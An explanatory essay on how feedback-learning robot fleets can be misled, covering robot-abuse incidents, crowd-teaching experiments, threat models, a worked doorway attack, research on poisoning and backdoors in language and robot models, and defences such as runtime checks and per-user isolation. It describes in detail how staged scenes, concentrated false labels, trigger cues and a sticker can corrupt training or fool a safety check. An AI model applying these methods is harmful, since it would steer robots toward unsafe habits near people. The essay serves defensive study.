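*Beyond the Uncanny Valley* (2025) defines robot abuse as behaviour that resembles aggression between people, from verbal harassment to deliberate destruction, and notes that it is often unprovoked. The operator of a learning fleet needs a wider definition, because someone can spoil an episode without aggression. In October 2026, police in Philadelphia arrested a 78-year-old retired professor who refused to move out of the path of an Avride delivery robot. According to Wilkins (2026), in *78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot*, she told reporters that she stands in front of these robots whenever she sees them because they take work from human couriers, and she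 plans to keep doing it.

Police in Denver attribute at least 30 egg attacks on Waymo's driverless taxis since September 2026 to one man. Police1's *Man has trapped Waymos in cones and egged them 30+ times* (2026) describes him trapping the cars behind traffic cones, throwing eggs at them and leaving. His car is registered to a company that leases vehicles to a rival ride service, which suggests a commercial motive but doesn't prove one.

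The Denver case also shows how one person can matter to a very large fleet. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week. The 30 incidents are therefore a tiny fraction of the company's data. But few people have any reason to shut a taxi in with cones, so one man may have supplied most of the recordings of that situation in Denver. Neither article describes Waymo training its cars on these encounters.

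*Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) describes vandalism that left a Waymo passenger helpless and in serious danger. A company might well want its cars to get away from the vandals in such cases, but it would be terrible if the cars learned to drive on when anyone else on the road is standing in front of them.

Many people are kind to robots, or at least cooperative. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) cites research in Estonia, where people freed delivery robots stuck in the snow, and in an American city, where some people helped stuck robots and others walked past. *Field Trial of a Queue-Managing Security Guard Robot* (Edirisinghe, Satake and colleagues, 2024) reports that visitors to an event in Japan generally did as the robot told them. The robot's recognisable job and the presence of event staff may both have helped.

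Some obstructions involve no hostile person. In late summer 2026, several delivery robots from the company Coco left their station in Chicago, changed route at the same time and clogged the pavement. Coco blamed a deployment error, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026).

News stories can't show how often people interfere with robots on ordinary delivery routes, because journalists write about the strange trips and skip the thousands of dull ones. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026) also describes field research on robots in busy streets as limited, and notes that companies now run many such robots outside researchers' control. The operators are therefore best placed to count incidents per trip. The studies above took place in malls, streets, laboratories and at events, so their results may not carry over to a hospital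 ward or a private home, where the same few people meet the robot every day.

### Crowds that taught robots on purpose

In a few experiments, researchers invited strangers to teach a robot. None was designed to measure hostile teaching, so operators can't use them to estimate what percentage of users will be trolls. The experiments do show how much a crowd can teach a robot and how honest people end up teaching it badly.

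For *RoboCrowd*, Mirchandani, Yuan and colleagues (2024) put a two-armed robot near a university café for two weeks. Visitors steered its arms by moving a matching pair of control arms, and could keep any sweets they picked up. Over 200 people recorded more than 800 episodes, and the researchers scored each one for quality. Training on the crowd's recordings and then on experts' demonstrations improved performance by up to 20% compared with training on the experts' demonstrations alone.

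This public access had several safeguards. Users signed in with a university card, filled in a consent form and took a short tutorial. Plexiglass separated them from the moving arms, software kept the arms from colliding, and a camera let the researchers check in remotely. People who have just identified themselves probably behave better than strangers on a street at night.

The sweets also affected what the robot could learn. People spent up to twice as long on tasks with sweets they preferred, and up to four times as long on tasks they found more engaging. People's preferences therefore determined which situations the data covered, even though nobody was being dishonest. A mall robot has a similar problem if what a seven-year-old enjoys most is seeing how it reacts to being blocked.

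People can also train robots remotely. In *Autonomous Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Asynchronous Human Feedback* (2023), a small wheeled robot learned to cross a living room full of obstacles. It started with about ten demonstrations, then explored for eight hours while 40 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, sent 453 comparisons, about 11 each. A robot arm learned to push a bowl from 200 labels by 22 people in an hour. These workers were not experts, but they were paid to help. Needing so few labels makes training cheaper, but it is also a reason to worry about who sends them.

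The most open of these experiments ran on Twitch, a live-streaming site popular with video game players. *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language* (Mahoor, Felag and Bongard, 2017) describes how viewers commanded and judged simulated robots around the clock for 31 days in 2017. Every three minutes, the command that viewers had typed most often took effect. Viewers typed "y" or "n" to say whether a robot had obeyed, and "l" or "d" to say whether they liked it.

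The votes decided which robots survived. Every 30 seconds, the program picked two robots at random and compared their scores. If one had done better on both obedience and popularity, without having had more turns on screen, a slightly altered copy of it replaced the other. A burst of false votes could therefore remove a good robot, and later honest votes could not bring it back.

Well-meaning viewers could also cast incorrect votes, because the video reached them late and a vote meant for one robot sometimes counted for the next. Mahoor and colleagues asked viewers to type the colour of the robot they were judging, which helps if they remember. The leaderboard gave a point for every vote or command, right or wrong, so a viewer could move up it by typing "y" repeatedly.

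They also defined a safe robot as one that can predict how people will judge its actions, but acknowledged that prediction alone is not enough to make a robot safe. If a crowd cheered whenever a robot broke something, the robot could predict the cheers perfectly and still be dangerous.

### How interference would look in training data

None of these incidents is a documented case of the public retraining a deployed fleet. It may have happened without outsiders knowing, since the evidence would be in a company's training records, and a passer-by who saw a robot take an odd detour couldn't tell a learned habit from a software fault.

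In the learning systems described earlier, a recording of the same behaviour would contain what the robot's cameras saw, how the robot moved and the outcome. It would not contain the reason for the outcome unless someone added it.

| What happens | What the recording may show | Possible false lesson |
|---|---|---|
| People block a corridor until time runs out | A timeout | Taking this corridor was a mistake |
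| Someone shoves the robot and a remote operator takes over | An intervention | The robot's movements before the shove were poor |
| Someone steals the parcel | An empty compartment at the destination | The delivery succeeded |
| A passer-by pulls the robot out of the snow | A completed delivery | Driving into deep snow is fine |
| Several robots from one fleet get in each other's way | Timeouts at the same place and time | The pavement is impassable |

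The shove is a particular problem for a system like Sirius, which treats whatever the robot did just before a takeover as poor. The operator was right to step in, but the system would mark down the robot's driving in the training data even though the robot had done nothing wrong.

Blocking works differently, because the outcome label is true. Suppose a delivery robot makes 100 trips through a mall's atrium. On 70 of them there are no children in view, and two of those trips fail. On the other 30 there are children in view, and one group of friends blocks the robot on 12 of those trips. The other 18 succeed. The robot's success rate is about 97% without children in view and 60% with them.

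In *Learning while Deploying*, each of those timeouts would receive a reward of 0. The value estimates for "atrium with children" would settle near 0.6 (a little lower after discounting). If a back corridor succeeds 85% of the time, training would favour it whenever a child is in view, even a child who never touched the robot. The habit would also persist, because a robot that avoids children records few new trips past them, and the old recordings of the blocked trips stay in the training data.

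Collective Experience Learning would instead use each of these failures to search for successful trips that looked similar, and the fleet would then practise those more. This is good if the robot in those trips waited for people to move, but if it squeezed through a narrow gap beside someone's legs, the fleet would practise that.

Protesters can therefore influence a fleet without an account or false labels. Someone who wants delivery robots off a street could block them there until the shared policy learned from the timeouts to go elsewhere. The Philadelphia professor wanted to stop the robots in front of her, and there is no sign that she meant to train them, but her protest might also have that effect on a fleet that learned from timeouts.

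### The rule about short people

Engineers wrote the Osaka robot's escape rule and could see exactly what it did, but it still shows how a sensible defence can harm people it was not aimed at. The children who attacked the robot were short, so the rule treated short people as a risk. Most adults are taller than 1.4 metres, but most young children and many people sitting in wheelchairs are not.

A mall robot might leave when a lost six-year-old walks up to it for help. The child is short, no adult is nearby, and the area may be quiet, and the model predicted abuse under those conditions. This is less likely in a busy mall full of parents. The rule also took crowding and the length of the encounter into account, so the robot didn't automatically leave when a short person approached.

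An engineer who hears a complaint about this can find the 1.4-metre figure and change it. A learned habit of avoiding children would be harder to edit because it would be spread across the network's weights. A policy shared between robots could also carry the habit from the mall to a school or a children's hospital where nobody had kicked a robot. The operator's abuse figures might improve after the update, and somebody would have to count the children who asked a robot for help and didn't get it to discover the harm.

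## Working out who could mislead a fleet and how much feedback it takes

Bored children, protesters, forum members and spammers have all interfered with machines, for different reasons and with different amounts of control. An operator should write those differences down before choosing defences. Security engineers call this a *threat model*. It describes who might attack a system, what they want, and what they can and cannot change. For a fleet that learns from feedback, it should also cover people who mean no harm, because careless labels enter training in the same way as malicious ones.

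### Who might do it

| Who | Why | What their feedback tends to look like | What holds them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playful users | To see what the robot will do | A burst of similar episodes, then nothing | Boredom |
| Careless users | To clear the screen and move on | The same label whatever happened | Very little, but they have no particular habit in mind |
| Aggrieved people | To keep robots out of a job or a street | Failures in one place, often truthfully labelled | Many have no account and can only create situations |
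| Organised groups | To teach one chosen habit | Matching labels on the same situation | The effort of staying coordinated |
| Commercial actors | To hurt a rival or favour a product | Ordinary-looking feedback, kept up for months | Cost, and the risk of exposure |

The cases described so far suggest these patterns but are too few to show how common each kind of person is. People can also move from one kind to another. A teenager who finds a funny trick may post it online, and within days a hundred people may be doing it on purpose.

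Careless users are probably the most common, but they're bad at teaching a robot a particular habit. Suppose a tenth of a fleet's users tap "success" after every episode. A movement that works 90% of the time then scores 91%, and one that works 20% of the time scores 28%, so the gap narrows but the better movement still scores much higher. Careless taps do more damage in a system such as Collective Experience Learning, which copies every episode marked as a success.

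An organised group is more dangerous when its members label consistently with one another. *Sync or Sink* (2025), a study of groups that try to steer a learning system together, finds that labelling mistakes are especially damaging to these efforts. Organisers may therefore do better with a few well-coordinated people than with a crowd. If ten people each give ten labels exactly as agreed, all 100 labels favour the group's aim. If twenty people each give ten labels but follow the plan only 60% of the time, 120 labels favour the aim and 80 oppose it, a net of 40 in favour.

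Commercial actors have the clearest reason to be patient. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a travel agent program that learns from ratings which flight providers its customers prefer. An airline would have an obvious interest in those ratings, as a food brand would in a robot that chooses which packet to take off the shelf. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, mention a firm that wants to push down a competitor's product. They also list ways an outsider could get at the feedback: sign up as a paid rater, bribe existing raters, create fake accounts, or infect real users' devices with software that submits answers. With bribed raters or infected devices, the false feedback comes from real people's accounts.

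A commercial attacker might be a data supplier rather than a user. *Targeting World Models to Compromise Robot Learning Pipelines* (Rathbun, Agha and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that sells recordings of robots at work. Its threat model is worth imitating because it lists the attacker's powers and constraints separately. The supplier can alter the video frames, but can't add dangerous movements or decide what the buyer trains. The recordings must look safe and produce a safe robot if the buyer uses them directly. The harm appears when the buyer feeds them to a *world model*, a program that predicts what a robot's cameras would see next and can therefore generate extra training episodes. In one experiment this planted a *backdoor*, bad behaviour that appears only in response to a certain cue or situation. The supplier also needs detailed access to a copy of the world model, which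 is plausible if the buyer uses a public one. Checks on customers' feedback would miss this attack because it works through purchased data.

### What each person can choose

Passers-by can usually choose only the situation a robot faces, for example by standing in front of it, while somebody else chooses the label. A customer can normally choose both, and in some systems can also take over and correct the robot. Paid raters label other people's episodes but can't set them up.

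None of these people can choose the robot's movements without a correction or demonstration channel, which slows down an attacker who can only label episodes. If the current policy squeezes past a person in one doorway episode out of a hundred, a group that stages 100 such episodes a day gets one chance a day to approve that behavior. If the policy does so in a quarter of them, the group gets 25 chances. The speed of the attack therefore depends partly on how often the robot already behaves this way, which an operator can measure.

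A threat model should also record what attackers know. Hiding the network's design may not help much. In simulated robot tasks, Wu and colleagues found that an attacker who didn't know the design did about as well as one who did.

### Ten people and a doorway

A hypothetical fleet has 1,000 robots with ten users each. Each robot completes 20 rated episodes a day, so the company receives 20,000 labels a day from 10,000 users. In 0.2% of ordinary episodes, or 40 a day across the fleet, a person is standing in a doorway that the robot needs to pass through.

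Ten users agree to stage that scene ten times a day each. They make up 0.1% of the users and supply 0.5% of the feedback, which is hardly noticeable in the company's totals. But the group now produces 100 of the roughly 140 doorway episodes a day. Their *situation share*, the fraction of all feedback about one kind of situation that comes from attackers, is 71%.

The group still can't tell the robots how to move. Suppose the policy waits for the person in three quarters of doorway episodes and squeezes past in the rest. Honest users mark 27 of the 30 waits they rate and 2 of the 10 squeezes as successes. The group marks all 25 of the squeezes it rates as successes and all 75 of the waits as failures.

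| What the robot does | Marked successful by honest users | Marked successful by everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Waits | 27 of 30 (90%) | 27 of 105 (26%) |
| Squeezes past | 2 of 10 (20%) | 27 of 35 (77%) |

A program trained only on that day's averages would now select squeezing past. If the same ten people had instead given 100 false labels to whatever their robots happened to be doing, they would affect a doorway episode about once every five days on average.

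The example leaves out several things that would slow the group down. The fleet in *Learning while Deploying* draws half of its training examples from older recordings, and if those include doorways, they dilute the new examples. Its other limits on how far the policy can move in one update would also slow the group. Staging ten episodes takes up half of a robot's day, so the group needs at least five robots.

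However, the effect of staged scenes can be slow to wear off. If the group stages scenes for one day and the company keeps all the recordings, honest users need more than three weeks to bring the group's share of doorway episodes below 10%.

### Experiments in which attackers gave only feedback

No published experiment has tested the doorway attack on a real fleet. The closest evidence about ratings comes from chatbots. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on defending AI systems against backdoors and secret loyalties, warns that outsiders could gradually shift a chatbot's behaviour, without breaking into anything, by coaxing bad answers out of it and giving those answers a thumbs-up.

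In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this attack at MIT. Their simulated attacker could write requests and rate the answers, but the model wrote every answer. The requests made a false answer roughly as likely as a true one, and the attacker approved the false ones. This balance matters because approval teaches little when the model already gives an answer every time, and nobody can approve an answer that it never gives. A robot's user can similarly set up a situation, see what the policy does, and reward the preferred outcome.

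In the main experiment, 200 of the 2,000 training examples came from the attacker and were about invented things, such as an animal that doesn't exist. On ordinary questions with two possible answers, the model chose the false one 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's requests had also included the question being tested. Since guessing would give 50%, the 51% shows that the model stopped reliably choosing the right answer. The 65% is better evidence that it had learned the false one. The model's score on a general knowledge test barely changed.

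The researchers also varied the amounts of good and bad feedback, this time with false financial news. With 100 bad examples among 10,000 clean ones, or about 1% of the data, the model chose the false story 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no bad examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the bad examples all push the model in the same direction, while the clean ratings mostly concern other subjects and so don't counteract them. For the same reason, honest reports didn't protect the made-up phrase in the spam filter example.

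There are good reasons not to apply these percentages directly to a commercial chatbot, let alone a robot:

- Both models had about 7 billion *parameters*, the adjustable numbers in a network, which is small by current standards.
- The effect mostly disappeared when the model had to answer in its own words. For invented facts and false news, training sets of up to 5,000 examples had no such effect even when 40% came from the attacker. With 10,000 examples, half of them bad, the model gave false answers 16% of the time.
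- The main experiments used a training method called KTO, which learns from single likes and dislikes. Under DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the model chose the false claim only about 11% of the time. Hillel and colleagues call the effects comparable, but 11% is far below 51–65%.

Computer code was the exception to the weak results on open questions. With 200 bad examples in a set of 2,000, the model wrote an insecure line in 60% of its programs. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it new information. If that also holds for robots, the first habits to worry about are those the policy already shows occasionally, such as squeezing past people.

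An earlier experiment found more resistance. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied a dishonest paid rater who wanted a chatbot to obey harmful requests whenever they contained a secret word. Training had two stages. First, a separate network called a *reward model* learned to predict which answers people prefer. Then the chatbot learned to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

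The rater needed only 0.5% of the comparisons, or 212, to cut the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the secret word was present. Getting the behaviour into the finished chatbot took about 5%, more than 2,000 comparisons. The chatbot seems to have had some protection because the rater couldn't label the answers it wrote in the second stage. Robots that learn through a value function may have some protection too, although nobody has measured how much. The attack also needed less data when it targeted a single harmful topic, and a bad habit in doorways is similarly narrow.

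Of the studies of false ratings, the one by Wu and colleagues comes closest to robots. They trained scoring rules on comparisons between short movements of simulated robots, then reversed some of the answers to make the movement that the honest rule ranked worst outrank others. Reversing random answers did little, but reversing carefully chosen ones worked much better, though the results varied by robot. For a one-legged hopping robot, the attack's success rate passed 60% with 5% of the answers reversed and reached about 90% with 10%. For a robot arm and a two-legged walker, it was only just over 50% even with 10% reversed.

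One of Wu and colleagues' methods reversed the comparisons that most resembled the target. When it could reverse only a few, it did nearly as well as the more mathematical attack, and the scoring rule's accuracy on other comparisons fell only slightly. This supports the idea that false feedback is most effective when it is concentrated. But the simulated attacker could search the whole data set for the best comparisons to reverse, while a robot's customers can label only their own episodes and would have to stage scenes to get the same concentration. Wu and colleagues also measured only the scoring rule, so the experiment doesn't show how a robot trained on it would behave.

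### Experiments with poisoned examples and demonstrations

Someone who supplies a whole example has more power than someone who only rates one, because the first person also chooses the behaviour. In a robot fleet, these experiments are most relevant to the demonstration and correction channels.

The best-known result is about text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a secret phrase came just before gibberish. At every model size, 250 documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the phrase, and 100 were not. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's text.

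They found the same pattern when they gave a finished model further training. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of bad examples, whether there were 1,000 clean ones or 100,000. This suggests that collecting more data is not enough to make a company safe.

250 documents isn't a reliable threshold for danger in robots, because the attacker wrote those documents in full and producing gibberish is a simple behavior to teach. More training on clean text also weakened a similar backdoor, and the researchers didn't test whether any backdoor would survive the full safety training that a commercial model goes through.

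A small experiment on a real robot arm needed far fewer examples. In *!Imperio, smolVLA*, Bühler and Schutera (2026) trained a small vision-language-action model to pick up a Lego brick and put it on a black square. They added either one or three bad demonstrations to 320 good ones. The bad demonstrations paired an instruction containing a secret word with a single fixed pose.

| Bad demonstrations added | Success with ordinary instructions | Success when the instruction contained the secret word |
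|---|---|---|
| None | About 50% | 27.8% |
| One | About 50% | 6.7% |
| Three | About 50% | 0% |

The odd word confused the arm even without any poisoning (first row), so the fair comparison for a single bad demonstration is 27.8% against 6.7%, or 25 successes against 6, each out of 90 trials. With three bad demonstrations, the arm went to a fixed pose and stayed there.

The steady 50% success rate shows that the arm could fail completely on cue while seeming no worse at its job. But the rate comes from only 30 trials per model, too few to rule out a drop of several points. Bühler and Schutera tested only one task, one robot and one secret word, and they made the bad demonstrations by editing recordings. An ordinary customer couldn't edit recordings through an app, though someone with a correction channel might be able to hold the arm still while giving an unusual instruction.

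It is unclear how the attack would scale. Bühler and Schutera estimate that matching their 1% share of bad episodes in a public collection of 22,900 robot episodes would take about 230 bad ones. If the number of bad episodes matters more than their percentage, as it did in Souly and colleagues' study, an attacker might need fewer.

An average score can fail to reveal that a robot was trained on poisoned data. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated racing car to copy recorded driving. They added a small red patch to some of the pictures recorded while the driver was accelerating, about 2.3% of all the data, and did not change the recorded actions. The trained car accelerated in 96% of pictures with the patch, compared with 31% for a car trained on clean data. Without the patch, its average score was 839, compared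 with 841 for the car trained on clean data.

A learned habit that is harmless most of the time can still be disastrous in a few situations. Accelerating on a straight road does little harm, so when the researchers showed the patch 100 times at random moments, the car's score fell only from 833 to 795. When they showed it only where accelerating was clearly wrong, such as on sharp bends, the average fell to about −4,700.

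Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, get even closer to complete control of a simulated robot arm. With 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, a cue made the arm carry out the attacker's chosen movement in 86.4% of trials, and the arm still completed 95.2% of its ordinary tasks. Their attacker also designs the cue and shapes the training, which a dishonest employee or a supplier of finished models could do but a customer with a feedback button could not.

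### Why the overall share is misleading

Souly and colleagues found that the number of bad examples was decisive and the amount of clean data hardly mattered, but in the doorway example the 40 honest episodes matter a lot. The results differ because ordinary text never contained the secret phrase. The attackers' situation share stayed at 100% however much clean text the researchers added, so only the number of bad examples mattered. People do stand in doorways in ordinary life, so honest users also give feedback on that situation, which lowers the attackers' share.

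A false lesson therefore needs enough examples for the network to learn it, and a large enough share of the situation that honest feedback doesn't cancel it. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) uses the symbol ξ (the Greek letter xi) for how common a group's chosen signal is in ordinary data, and makes the group's success depend on both ξ and the group's size. If attackers supply a small fraction α of all feedback and spend all of it on one situation, then:

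situation share ≈ α / (α + ξ)

For the doorway, α is 0.005 and ξ is 0.002, which gives 0.71. The same ten people would have very different shares of other situations:

| How often the situation arises | Honest episodes a day | Share held by ten people staging 100 a day | People needed to supply half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of episodes | 2,000 | 5% | 200 |
| 1% | 200 | 33% | 20 |
| 0.2% (the doorway) | 40 | 71% | 4 |
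| 0.01% | 2 | 98% | 1 |

In the last row, one person can produce more episodes than everyone else, but ten a day may be too few to change the policy until several weeks' worth have accumulated. If the fleet grew to 10,000 robots, honest users would produce 400 doorway episodes a day and the group's share would fall to 20%. If only the attackers ever create a situation, their share of its episodes stays at 100% however large the fleet grows.

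An operator can make this table for a real fleet without knowing anything about the attackers. The useful rows are situations where a wrong habit could hurt somebody, such as when a child is on the floor or a person is carrying something hot. If such a situation comes up only twice a day across the whole fleet, it needs protection even when 99.9% of all feedback is honest.

The closest published support for situation share comes from image recognition. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) targeted groups of similar pictures instead of whole data sets. Adding 126 bad examples caused a 74% error rate on one group of photographs, while accuracy on the others stayed about the same. In a face recognition task, 29 examples raised the error on one group by 50%. The attack needed no secret cue because the pictures in the group were ordinary, so it matches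 the doorway better than most backdoor experiments do, although the attackers supplied pictures as well as labels.

A 71% share still doesn't mean a 71% chance of success. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) reports that some groups in a data set are much easier to attack than others. A robot may have learned from thousands of demonstrations to keep its distance from people, and a few hundred labels might not overturn that. The same labels might change how it behaves around an open dishwasher door, because it may have learned much less about that.

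The overall share is still useful for predicting a general loss of quality, such as careless labelling might cause. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse language models became at predicting clean text as the poisoned fraction ε grew. The damage roughly followed this rule:

damage ≈ C × εᵃ

C and a are constants fitted to the results. In a simple theory, a should be 2. A well-trained model sits at the nearly flat bottom of a smooth valley of error, so a small push sideways raises the error very little. Doubling the poison doubles the push and quadruples the increase in error. In the actual training runs, a wasn't a whole number and changed with model size and training length, so 2 isn't a reliable value for forecasting how a robot fleet will decline. The rule also describes average quality, which ten people in doorways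 would hardly affect.

Adding clean examples of the same situation normally helps, but *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that it can strengthen a poisoned lesson when the bad examples share a cue that the clean ones lack. In one experiment, 600 bad examples asked for the name of a bird, mentioned a user called Michael, and gave a name that had gone out of use. A model trained on these alone answered general questions from Michael in a 19th-century style at most 10% of the time. Adding 20,000 examples with other users and modern bird names raised the figure to 72%.

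Clarke and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. In the bad examples, Michael and the bird question always appear together, so those examples alone don't show the model which one calls for old-fashioned language. The clean examples pair the bird question, without Michael, with a modern answer, which leaves Michael as the likely reason. The number of bad examples still mattered, because a second model trained on 100 of them instead of 600, in a set of the same total size, used the old style only 7.7% of the time.

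Suppose the ten people in the doorway always carry a red umbrella. In the 40 honest episodes a day, nobody carries one, and users mark most waits as successes and most squeezes as failures. By the same logic, those honest labels could teach the policy that the umbrella makes squeezing past acceptable. The group accounts for 71% of doorway episodes, but close to 100% of those with a red umbrella. Clarke and colleagues experimented with language models and a program that reads handwritten digits, not with robots or ratings, so this possibility needs testing. An operator also can't list every situation in advance, because an attacker can create a new one by bringing an umbrella.

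## Deciding what feedback may change, and for whom

In the doorway example, ten people could change how 1,000 robots treat someone standing in the way, because the company let anyone's feedback alter any behaviour on every robot. A company can prevent much of this without working out which users are honest, by deciding which behaviours no feedback may alter and which robots any other change may affect.

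### Limits that no feedback can change

For a home robot, the fixed limits would cover how hard the arms can push, how fast they can move near people, and places the robot may never go, such as the edge of a staircase. They would also include the emergency stop and a few rules about people, such as never holding boiling water above a child. Engineers set these limits, and no rating, correction or demonstration can change them.

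The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a law on machinery, takes the same approach. The manufacturer must set the limits of a machine's safety functions as part of the risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. A machine whose behaviour evolves must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Control systems must also withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". After Tay, a company that gives the public a feedback button would struggle to argue that pranks were unforeseeable.

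The law may not cover every home robot, because it excludes household appliances that fall under separate European rules on low-voltage or radio equipment. A robot that loads the dishwasher could be either covered or excluded.

Anyone nearby should be able to press the robot's emergency stop, and where a machine needs one, the European Union requires it to work in every operating mode. The company should decide separately whether pressing it also trains the robot, since needless presses could mark good behaviour as bad, just as needless takeovers can. The company can avoid this by sending recordings of emergency stops to staff instead of straight to training.

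### A separate check on every movement

More training can change a limit that a robot learned only from training examples. Engineers therefore put a separate program called a *runtime check* between the policy and the motors. One common type uses a *control barrier function*. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes these functions as fast and minimally invasive, and cites systems that use them to correct a vision-language-action model's movements without changing the model.

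The engineers first write a function h that is zero or more whenever the robot's situation is safe. The check then allows a movement only if:

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h)

Here α is a function that shrinks to zero as h does, so h may fall quickly when the robot is far from danger but only slowly when it is close. Suppose the robot's hand must stay at least 0.3 metres from a person's face. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.3. With α(h) = 2h, the hand may approach at up to 2 × (d − 0.3) metres a second, which is 1 metre a second at 0.8 metres, 0.2 at 0.4 metres, and zero at 0.3 metres. If the policy outputs an approach speed of 0.6 metres a second, the check allows it at 0.8 metres but reduces it to 0.2 metres a second at 0.4 metres. When several limits apply at once, the check searches for the permitted movement closest to the policy's output.

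A million false labels could teach the policy to lunge at somebody's face without changing the 0.3 in that formula. The protection still depends on the robot measuring the distance correctly and braking in time, and the simple version above assumes the person stands still.

The company also has to keep the check out of the training loop. Some checks use a world model to predict whether a movement will end badly. *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots and their defences, warns that attackers can target that prediction. In its example, a sticker near a glass door corrupts what the robot sees, so the check finds no obstacle and approves a path into the door. The survey recommends a second monitor that doesn't rely on the same model. Feedback creates a similar risk, because one false lesson can get into both the policy and the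 check if the same customer recordings train both.

### Unsafe habits made of safe movements

Suppose a robot slowly squeezes past someone in a doorway, 35 centimetres away. Every movement passes the check, but a person with a walking frame might step back and fall. A robot could also put bleach on a low shelf without breaking a speed limit.

*Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) separates hazards that engineers can describe as physical states, such as a collision, from those that depend on what is happening in the scene. Runtime checks handle the physical kind much better. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a check works only when engineers can express the action, the situation and the limit in a form it can evaluate. To enforce the rule "Keep bleach away from children", a robot would have to recognise bleach, know that a child lives there and predict who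 will come into the room later.

*CSF* (2026) tries to narrow this gap with plain-language rules. For each rule, the program that generates the robot's movements produces an example of the unsafe behaviour and a safe alternative. The system chooses which rules apply based on the command and the objects or people in the scene, so it can allow a movement in an empty room and block the same movement near a person. Somebody still has to think of each rule, as Microsoft found when it gave Tay prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects.

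The engineers must also decide what the robot should do when the check rejects a movement. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) notes that sudden braking can spill a hot drink and that freezing can make a robot unstable. Each kind of job therefore needs a safe fallback, such as lowering the cup onto the nearest surface.

*Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that a safety check can also leave a robot stuck at the edge of an obstacle, safe but without a route around it. A fleet that learns from the resulting timeouts could start avoiding the area, just as it could if children blocked a corridor.

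### Sorting everything else

Most of what people want to teach a robot is harmless and concerns only them. The company can sort lessons by whom they should affect and then choose where to store them.

| What someone teaches | Whom it may affect | Where the company keeps it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push harder when something blocks the arm | Nobody | Fixed limit | The company's safety engineers |
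| Bring my tea in the blue cup | That person | Stored preference | That person |
| Keep further away from me | That person | Stored preference, with a minimum set by the company | That person |
| Plates go in the left cupboard | The household | Household memory | Any adult resident |
| Fold towels in thirds | The household | Household memory or adapter | Any adult resident |
| Stay out of the study | The household | Household memory | Any resident can add the rule, but only an adult can lift it |
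| Hold wet glasses lower down | Every robot, once confirmed | Shared policy | The company, after other households confirm the lesson |
| Wait for people in doorways | Every robot | Shared policy | The company, using staff trials as well as customers' recordings |

The table gives people more freedom to make the robot cautious than to make it bold. If the company's minimum passing distance is half a metre, the robot can use:

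distance = the larger of 0.5 metres and the distance requested

If someone asks the robot to stay 1 metre away, it does, but if they ask for 10 centimetres, it keeps to its minimum of 50. Requests for a large distance can also cause problems, because a robot that stays 3 metres away from everyone is useless in a small kitchen. A request should therefore apply only to the person who made it.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with long-term memory, offers a good rule for storing lessons: anything an agent writes to shared storage "must narrow or preserve scope, never silently widen it". A grandmother's request for the robot to speak louder shouldn't become the setting for the whole house just because she spoke last. If a lesson is to apply to more people, someone should make that decision openly and record it.

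### Three ways to keep a lesson at home

Per-user isolation means that what one user or household teaches a robot doesn't affect anyone else's robot. The simplest method is to store preferences outside the policy and feed them in as an extra input. In the earlier notation, π_θ(A | o, g) becomes π_θ(A | o, g, p), where p is the person's preference. The trained numbers, θ, stay the same for everyone.

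*Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) does this with a few photographs of the user's cup. A program finds the cup in the camera picture, highlights it and rewrites the instruction to match. *TacStyle* (2026) converts a request in ordinary language into a few numbers for the policy. The robot's movement changes in proportion to changes in these numbers. A preference stored this way is easy to delete, and a malicious one can only trigger things the policy already does.

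Limits on feedback also restrict how much honest users can teach robots. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026) tested six robot policies on household-style tasks and found that leading models failed to follow users' preferences without extra training.

An *adapter* can provide that training for one household. It is a small set of extra weights that the company adds to the shared network. For each layer it modifies:

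household weights = W + B × A

The company keeps the shared weights, W, fixed and trains only B and A on the household's recordings. If a layer has 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, W contains about 4.2 million numbers. With B and A each 16 numbers wide, the adapter contains 65,536, or 1.6% as many.

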